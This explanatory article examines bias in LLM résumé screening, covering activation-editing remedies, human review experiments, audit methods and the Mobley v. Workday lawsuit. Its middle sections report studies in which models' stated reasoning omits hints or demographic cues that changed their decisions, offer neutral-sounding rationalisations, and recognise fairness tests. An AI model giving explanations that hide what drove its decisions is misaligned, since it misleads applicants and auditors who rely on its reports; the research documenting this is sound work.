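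Adding a company's commitment to diversity to the prompt hasn't worked reliably either. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested this and asking for reasons on older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Neither change consistently reduced the difference between men and women. The study is a rough guide at best, because it measures bias using p-values, which reflect how certain a difference is rather than how large. A clearer finding is that asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

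Asking for reasons didn't reliably help in Singapore either. The average gap between the most and least successful groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons, although some models improved. An employer who asks for reasons to make a system more transparent could easily change who passes, and how many, without meaning to.

Combining an instruction with redaction doesn't guarantee equal pass rates. Anzenberg and colleagues used both, and the nine LLMs they tested still had adverse impact ratios for race between 0.64 and 0.81, though the groups' applications may also have differed.

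### Editing the model's internal activity

Each layer of an LLM turns every piece of text in a résumé into a long list of numbers, called an activation. If activations for Black and white candidates differ consistently, software can reduce that difference while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps at every layer.

1. They ran the model on Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, which LLMs had written, and averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as Black and white people.
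2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, **u**.
3. They calculated each group average's position along that direction and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model later read a résumé, they moved each activation **v** to the midpoint and left everything else about it unchanged:

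**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

They did the same for gender, and applied both edits to every piece of text.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and ignore the adjustment for normal variation. Group A's average is (9, 12) and group B's is (3, 4). The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). The position of group A's average along this direction is

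0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 12 = 15

By the same calculation, group B's is 5, so the midpoint is 10. Now the model reads a résumé with a name from group A, and the activation is (12, 11). Its position is 16, which is 6 past the midpoint, so the edit moves it back by 6:

(12, 11) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.4, 6.2)

With a name from group B, the same résumé gives (7.2, 4.6). Its position is 8, so the edit moves it forward by 2:

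(7.2, 4.6) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.4, 6.2)

The two versions are now identical, so the later layers can't process them differently. In a real model, an activation has thousands of numbers, and the versions also differ in ways that a single direction doesn't capture. The edit therefore makes them more alike but not identical.

A simpler method would set the position to zero instead of the midpoint. In early trials this worked for two of the models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

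The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the college résumés, although the researchers had built it from texts unrelated to colleges. One advantage over deleting names is that the same edit can reduce the influence of clues nobody thought to redact.

The table shows the costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, and the interview rates come from the realistic setting.

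| Model | MMLU score before and after the edit | Share of candidates interviewed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was negligible for two models but 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks write that the changes in interview rates mainly reflect the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by lifting one half of the candidates raises the average by only 6 points, so closing both a racial and a gender gap of that size would add at most 12. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. An employer could correct for this by adjusting the cut-off, but only if they noticed it. The researchers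 didn't test whether the edited models were still as good at recognising the better candidate.

The method requires access to the model's weights (its learned parameters). An employer can apply it to an open model on its own machines, but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because customers can only send them requests. For those models, only the developer or a host with access to the weights could make the edit.

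No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed about half the racial bias from two small models but didn't carry over well to differently worded prompts. *DSO* (2025) tested related methods on a hiring task with two small models that process both images and text. In the larger model, measured bias was 28.0% with no remedy, 27.5% with an instruction, and 27.3% and 27.9% with two simpler internal edits. An edit learned through training halved bias to 14.0%, while accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.9%. These results don't contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because the models, task and edits all differ, but they suggest that simple edits won't work everywhere.

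### Human review

Many employers have a person check the software's recommendations, and some laws require it. This helps only if the person is willing to overrule the software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States.

Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

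Participants first chose candidates without help. They then did three more rounds with recommendations they believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had set them in advance. Some recommendations were balanced, some favoured one group about as much as three real embedding models do, and some included only one group. The table shows how often participants chose two white candidates and one other.

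| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Leaned towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Leaned towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

The often-quoted figure of 90% comes from the most extreme condition, in high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner or construction manager. With the more realistic, moderate bias, the figure was about 75%. The recommendations favoured the group almost exactly as often, so the reviewers corrected practically none of the bias.

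The candidates were about equally good, so participants didn't end up with worse candidates by following the recommendations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate because software recommended one. But in a real shortlist, many candidates near the cut-off are hard to tell apart, and a small bias in the scorer matters most for them. Most participants also weren't professional recruiters, but those with more hiring experience did no better.

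Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to help a little. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people associate racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Half the participants took it first, which made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The result also doesn't show that people followed the recommendations any less, only that their choices shifted somewhat between high-status and low-status jobs.

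Distrusting the software did little to protect people from its influence. Among people who rated the recommendations as poor, the chance of choosing mostly white candidates for high-status jobs fell by 44.6% when the software recommended only candidates from the other group. People gave these ratings after making their choices, so the ratings may partly reflect how the task had gone.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters with automated matching on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, and lists were fairer when people deliberated more. Wilson and colleagues' participants also chose evenly when they had no help. These results suggest that reviewers might choose more fairly if they did so before seeing the software's score. Neither study tested this order directly, and it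 would lose much of the time the software is supposed to save.

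## Why a single decision is hard to trace to an undisclosed detail

A paired test can show that a cue changed some of the decisions in a batch, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether the scorer would have passed her own application without the cue. She could check the model's stated reasons (the explanation or step-by-step reasoning it writes alongside its decision), have someone rerun her application, or try to infer the answer from the results for the whole group.

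### Hints that models use but don't mention

Most of the evidence on the reasons models give comes from exam-style questions, where researchers can plant a hint and check whether it changes the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that pointed towards a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the hints changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

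Young ran a similar experiment on twelve openly available models, all trained to reason at length before answering. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint, always pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced, and another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint. (The table omits a sixth kind, which only reordered the options.)

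| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

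The lowest figure may be too low. Young ran each version only once, so some answers will have switched by chance, with no influence to acknowledge. The earlier-conversation hint changed only about 11% of answers, so chance could account for a larger share of its switches.

The measured rate at which models acknowledge using a hint also depends on the judging method and the test. A keyword search combined with a panel of three LLMs put the overall rate at 82.6%, compared with 69.7% when Claude was the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' test, and Young attributes the difference partly to blunter hints.

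Where the acknowledgment appears matters more to a rejected applicant. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Either way, an employer who stores only the final answer will lose most of the mentions.

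Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. It correctly compared the hemispheres in one answer to the first question, but in one answer to the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

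Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of strong contradictions of this kind ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers accept that reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls, so some of these answers may not be rationalisations. But the pattern resembles Karvonen and Marks's finding that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for racially skewed hiring decisions.

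In some newer models, much of the written reasoning seems to have little to do with the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 study of sixteen models, found that fewer than 18% of reasoning steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive, which a good model can presumably do without any steps, so the low figures may not carry over to a close decision about a job applicant.

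### Searching for cues that nobody thought to test

An auditor who can't rely on stated reasons has to guess which details to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the guessing. An LLM reads a few applications and proposes details that might matter. For each detail, the software creates two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the detail and one that plays it down or removes it, and the tested model decides on both. The software reports the detail if it shifts decisions significantly, by McNemar's test, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

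The researchers tried this on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The models usually didn't mention gender or race in their reasoning. The search also found preferences that auditors seldom test for. QwQ-32B offered interviews 4 points more often to applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language.

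Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the applicant's religion was changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. A few of the flips were probably random, so in those cases there was no influence of religion for the model to cite.

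When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the software detected 85% of the biases. However, it can find only biases that the LLM proposes, and a figure such as 3.7 points describes 2,500 applications as a group and doesn't show which applicants' outcomes changed because of religion.

### Why neither silence nor a mention settles it

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 attempts, the model chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age in 62% of the first set and 72% of the second, but never mentioned gender. Someone who read only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect that gender affected the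 choice.

A model may also cite something that made no difference. Matton and colleagues described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never their wealth, which had a large effect. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose when the question mentioned wealth, but often named the man who was asking for help when wealth was left out. The effect of wealth therefore came partly from the model's caution about sensitive subjects, not simply from prejudice.

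Grok 4.1 Fast mentions background unusually often. In the automated search, it mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. On loan applications, it sometimes called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Without a paired test, the reader can't tell whether that remark is accurate or the detail influenced the decision anyway. A paired test is also needed for the date and age labels that Marioriyad and colleagues tested, because models rarely mentioned them even when the labels changed their verdicts.

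Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than false, because any explanation in words has to summarise a very large computation. They sampled many explanations for each question. When the question included a hint about a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the chance stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata. Whether a particular explanation mentions an influence is therefore partly luck.

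Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence a model through reasoning that never mentions it. In hiring, a graduation year of 1989 could similarly prompt a model to check for outdated skills and mark the applicant down for the gaps it finds. The model's explanation may be accurate in citing those gaps as the reason for the low score. But if the model wouldn't have looked for them on a younger applicant's résumé, the year still changed the result.

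### Rerunning the decision

The more direct approach is to score the application again with the cue changed. With an LLM, the tester first has to reconstruct everything the model received, including the exact text that the parser passed on and the whole prompt. The whole prompt matters because adding a company's details widened racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. The tester also needs the model version and settings, such as temperature and how much reasoning the model may do.

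If the system compares applicants, the rerun also needs the other applicants in their original order, because a rejection that seems due to an applicant's name may be due to her place in the list. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four LLMs with 210 résumés and found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one the models picked. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank candidates in groups of four. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the margins of error were too wide to show that position mattered more.

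Showing the model both versions at once would simplify the rerun, but a tie in this artificial comparison is weak evidence of how the model treated the application among real competitors. Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked such candidates equal every time when the instructions allowed ties, whether the versions differed in a name or just in a hobby. When the researchers later asked the models what the requests were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias.

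The model that made the decision may no longer be available. OpenAI eventually stops accepting requests to old models through its standard interface. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, according to the schedule quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. An applicant it rejected could then have her file scored by the suggested replacement, GPT-5.5, but the result would be evidence about a different model. An employer who uses an open model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

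Even the right model may give a different answer to the same request. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always prevent this, and users can't set it at all for GPT-5, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out. One cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in an article quoted by Willison (2025). Batch size can affect the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change a close decision.

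Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, had two current models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each score 191 invented borderline applications three times to measure how often decisions changed. At the original strict cut-off, only 2 applications with GPT-5.5 and 5 with Opus 4.7 both passed and failed. At lower cut-offs, reached by about a quarter of GPT-5.5's scores and a fifth of Opus 4.7's, the numbers rose to 15 and 14. Even three consistent results don't prove that a decision is stable. In 11 of the 71 cases where an application passed all three times at the lower cut-offs, it failed at least once in three further runs.

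Many reruns of both versions can overcome this randomness. Suppose an application passes 60% of the time with cue A and 50% with cue B. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require nearly 400 runs of each version. An LLM makes that many runs affordable, but they would show only that cue B lowered the applicant's chances. In every 100 runs, she would fail about 40 times with cue A and 50 with cue B. If cue B never helps her, it accounts for 10 of those 50 failures, so there is a one-in-five chance that it caused her actual rejection.

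### From the group to one applicant

In the earlier worked example, 530 of the 1,000 applications failed with cue B. Of these, 45 would have passed with cue A, or

45 / 530 = 8.5%

The other 485 would have failed either way. If all we know about an applicant is that she had cue B and failed, the chance that she failed because of the cue is about 8.5%, even though the effect on the group is clear.

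The true share could be smaller because some flips may be random. Another 15 applications flipped in favour of cue B. If those flips were noise, about 15 of the 45 in the other direction probably were too. That would leave 30 rejections caused by the cue, or 5.7%.

The auditor could calculate the 8.5% only because each application was scored both ways. Suppose the auditor knows just the two totals, 500 passes with cue A and 470 with cue B. Let *x* be the number of applications that pass only with A, and *y* the number that pass only with B. As before, the two totals differ only because of the flips, so

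*x* − *y* = 500 − 470 = 30

Since *y* can't be negative, *x* is at least 30. It also can't exceed 500, the number that pass with A. The cue therefore caused between 5.7% (30 / 530) and 94% (500 / 530) of the 530 rejections. All three columns below fit the same two pass rates.

| | Smallest possible *x* | Paired test | Largest possible *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both ways | 470 | 455 | 0 |
| Pass only with A | 30 | 45 | 500 |
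| Pass only with B | 0 | 15 | 470 |
| Fail both ways | 500 | 485 | 30 |
| **Share of B's rejections caused by the cue** | **5.7%** | **8.5%** | **94%** |

In the last column, the decision flips for nearly every application, and cue B helps almost as many people as it hurts. The pass rates alone don't rule this out, although no sensible scorer behaves that way. An expert who puts the share near the bottom of the range is assuming that cue B rarely helps anyone, which is often reasonable but needs separate evidence.

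The range is narrower when few applicants pass. Bertrand and Mullainathan found callback rates of 9.65% for applications with white names and 6.45% for those with Black names, so 93.55% of the applications with Black names got no callback. By the same calculation, between 3.4% (3.2 / 93.55) and 10.3% (9.65 / 93.55) of these would have got a callback with a white name. The experiment is strong evidence of discrimination, but roughly nine in ten of these applications would have got no callback with a white name either.

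### Details that change several things at once

Even if many reruns show that a college name lowered an applicant's chances, it would still be unclear what the model was reacting to. In their test of historically Black colleges, Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region and academic focus, and that they can't definitively isolate race.

One response is to divide a trait's total effect into parts. *PopResume* (2026) does this with about 60,800 résumés in five occupations, built from population statistics so that background and qualifications correlate roughly as they do in real life. For race or another protected trait, it separates the part of the effect that comes through education and work experience from the part that comes through proxies such as name and address. The needs of the job may justify the first part, but the second is much harder to defend.

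A college name doesn't fit neatly into either part, so the auditor has to decide where to count it. If it counts as education, a preference based on the college's association with race will look like a preference for qualifications, but if it counts as a proxy for race, a preference for the college's good teaching will look like discrimination.

Some scholars object more fundamentally to tests that claim to change a person's race or sex and keep everything else the same. In a 2019 law review article, the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that race is a social category, made up partly of how others treat people and of what their names, neighbourhoods and schools mean to others. In her view, researchers therefore can't switch race on and off separately, like a treatment in a drug trial. The question "Would she have got the job if she were white, all else being equal?"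 then has no clear answer, because much of "all else" is part of race.

Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu made a similar argument about sex and machine learning in 2020. Researchers often draw sex as one box in a causal diagram, with arrows to supposed effects such as what a person chooses to study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of these effects are part of what being a woman or a man means in a given society. If so, a causal arrow misdescribes the relationship, and no one can change the box for sex while holding the others fixed.

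Auditors face this problem in practice when they edit a résumé. If they change Emily to Greg and her résumé mentions the women's rugby team, they must decide whether his should mention the men's team, the same team or no team. Each choice assumes something about which details depend on a person's sex and which are particular to the individual.

The usual reply is that an audit only changes a signal of race, such as the applicant's name. An auditor can replace the name and leave every other word alone. Whether the file would then have passed is a factual question, and answering it doesn't require settling what race is. This reply is stronger for software than for human employers because the auditor can, in principle, list everything the model received.

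If the same application scores lower under the name "Lakisha" than under "Emily", the name made a difference, but it may suggest class or age as well as race. To call the result racial discrimination, the auditor needs to explain what race is and why these names stand for it. The date on an exam script doesn't raise this problem, because an auditor can change it without changing anything about the pupil.

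## Proving it in court

A rejected applicant who sues in the United States must convince the court that her claim is more likely true than not. This standard is lower than scientific proof, but it is hard to meet with only a rejection email. What she must prove depends on whether she alleges disparate treatment or disparate impact, and on which protected trait is involved.

An applicant claiming disparate treatment usually has to show that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified and was rejected, and that similar people outside the group were treated better or something else about the rejection suggests discrimination. Judge Rita Lin listed these elements in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in the case against the software supplier Workday. The applicant also has to show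 intent, and the employer's knowledge that a policy would hurt her group isn't enough.

Intent is fairly easy to show if somebody typed in an age limit, as iTutorGroup allegedly did. With a trained model, it is unclear whose intent would count. Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a supplier whose tool secretly screens out everyone from historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know about the screening. If a model learned the same preference from its training data, the supplier might not know either.

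### How much the trait must have mattered

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A claimant can win under Title VII by proving that one of these traits was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also played a part. The standard for age is stricter. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a worker suing under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act must prove that the employer would have decided differently but for her age, though age doesn't have to be the only cause.

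Suppose the pass mark is 70, a scorer takes off 3 points because of a protected trait, and the claimant can prove intent. An applicant whose work earns 72 gets 69, so the deduction changes the result and she can win whether the trait is race or age. An applicant whose work earns 60 would have failed anyway. She loses if the trait is age. If it is race, she may still win, but the court can't award her damages or order the employer to hire her if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway.

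An audit alone would rarely satisfy the age standard for one person. In the previous section's worked example, an applicant with cue B who failed had only about an 8.5% chance of having failed because of the cue.

A disparate impact claim avoids this difficulty at first, because the claimant compares groups and doesn't need to prove intent. She must show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Age claims are easier to defend, because the employer needs to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. An employer whose scorer favoured recent software skills would have a good chance of proving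 this.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). The order doesn't prevent private lawsuits, but applicants who bring them can expect less help from the government.

### Suing the supplier

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on automated screening. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), he complained in June 2021 to the EEOC, which dismissed his charge in November 2022. He sued Workday on 21 February 2023, saying he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs since 2018. He later amended the complaint to say more than 100 jobs since 2017, all at companies that used Workday's platform. He says every application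 failed, including one to Hewlett Packard for a job that closely matched the contract work he was already doing there.

Mobley sued Workday, the software supplier, and none of the employers. Federal discrimination law applies to employers, their agents and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software company is none of these. In the July 2024 ruling, Lin agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself and hadn't plausibly alleged that Workday recruits people for employers. But she held that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated a task to it that they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates.

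Lin described an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birth date and drops everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product has no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did take part in that decision, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from a human contractor doing the same job. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could escape the law by handing their decisions to a program.

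Mobley's applications listed a degree from Morehouse (a historically Black men's college), a 1995 graduation date and a long work history, though he doesn't claim to have stated his race or age. Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred both traits from these details. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, but he may ask to restore those claims if evidence emerges. The disparate-impact claims continued.

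A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume the factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore established that a supplier can be sued as an agent in that court, but it did not decide whether Workday's tools had put anyone at a disadvantage.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other people can join by opting in. Four more applicants over 40 had already joined Mobley. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit*, the five said they had submitted over 3,000 applications between them.

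Lin explained in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the standard at this stage is low. The plaintiffs had to make substantial allegations that a single policy affected them all, and the main consequence of certification was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. Workday could try to break up the collective after both sides had gathered evidence.

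The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The AI must not have recommended hiring them, and Workday must have either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Lin left it to the two sides to agree on what counts as a recommendation. A "low" match could count as a denial, she wrote, but it was an open question whether anything below "strong" would.

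Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected on its platform during the period, so the notice might invite claims from hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. She also didn't require members to have been qualified for the jobs, because their shared complaint was that they had to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later for damages, which the court might decide person by person after ruling on liability for the whole group.

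Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*.

### Whether the age law protects applicants

In January 2026, Workday argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had already taken that view. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected it on 6 March. She followed an earlier ruling from her own district and gave weight to the EEOC's long-standing position that the law covers applicants. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that the charity arm of AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, had supported the plaintiffs, arguing that the statute protects "any individual".

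In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, could still side with the other two courts after a final judgment. The federal age claim would then fail even if the plaintiffs had proved a disparity.

The plaintiffs have also added claims under California's discrimination law, although some of them live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin dismissed these claims in March because the plaintiffs had not stated a connection to California, then allowed an amended version on 22 June in which they alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday would be liable under this law for its own conduct, whether or not its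 customers were liable too. A California supplier could therefore face claims under state law from applicants anywhere in the country.

The June ruling also involved a proxy for health. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has had cancer and has asthma. Lin had dismissed her disability claim in March because Hughes hadn't explained how the software could discriminate against her. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing doubted that screening tools could detect either condition. The amended complaint suggested that the tools could infer illness from medical leave and gaps in employment. The dispute was over whether Lin had given the plaintiffs permission to add these allegations. She allowed them, but didn't find that any tool penalises gaps.

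Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it, so the dismissal is not evidence for or against such bias.

### What the challenged tools do

The plaintiffs are now challenging three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also return "pending" or "unable to score". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Fetch searches for people who might suit an open job, including past applicants. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

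Customers choose whether to turn these features on. Workday said in a statement that its technology looks only at job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

Even if that is true, the tool could still have a disparate impact. Older applicants may list older software or describe the same skill in dated terms, so a tool that compared only skills could rate them lower on average. Workday or its customers could reply that up-to-date skills are a reasonable factor other than age, and the case might then depend on whether the tool measured skills well.

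### The plaintiffs' evidence

The plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action on 14 September 2026. People who fit the definition of a class are normally included without having to opt in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability.

Much of the publicly described evidence is circumstantial. Mobley says he applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected at 1:50. Other plaintiffs report rejections within minutes or in the middle of the night. A recruiter probably didn't read those applications, but the timing doesn't show what criteria the software used. An employer can set up the software to reject people just as quickly based on a simple question, such as whether they have a licence or a work permit. Under Lin's reasoning, Workday wouldn't be responsible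 for a rule that the employer alone chose.

Mobley's Morehouse degree could have given the tools information about his race, but it doesn't show that they used it. To support the claim that they did, the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces past biases, which Workday denies.

The number of rejections is harder to interpret than it looks. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is roughly one offer for every 13 applications, or 7.6%. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance, independently of the others, the probability of 100 failures in a row would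 be

(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. But chances vary widely between applicants and jobs. For someone with a 3% chance each time, the probability is nearly 5%, and with so many people applying, a large number of them will have records like Mobley's for reasons unrelated to race or age. Lin thought the record made the claim plausible, which was all he needed in 2024. At trial, the plaintiffs will need a comparison with similar applicants who are younger, white or not disabled.

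### What the plaintiffs couldn't obtain

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney–client privilege protected the tests' data, code and results. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the company used the tests to get legal advice, and it hadn't submitted them to a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that Workday advertises its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege.

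Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June. The law firm Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* recommends the same arrangement to other companies, but warns that a company which used favourable results in its defence would risk having to disclose the data behind them. If other suppliers follow this advice, applicants may find it hard to obtain the most useful evidence about a tool even when it exists.

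Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. A year earlier, Lin had expected Workday to be able to get the information needed to notify applicants, since its contracts make an exception for court orders. The plaintiffs could ask the employers directly, but some of the employers they subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce its reports to the government about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring.

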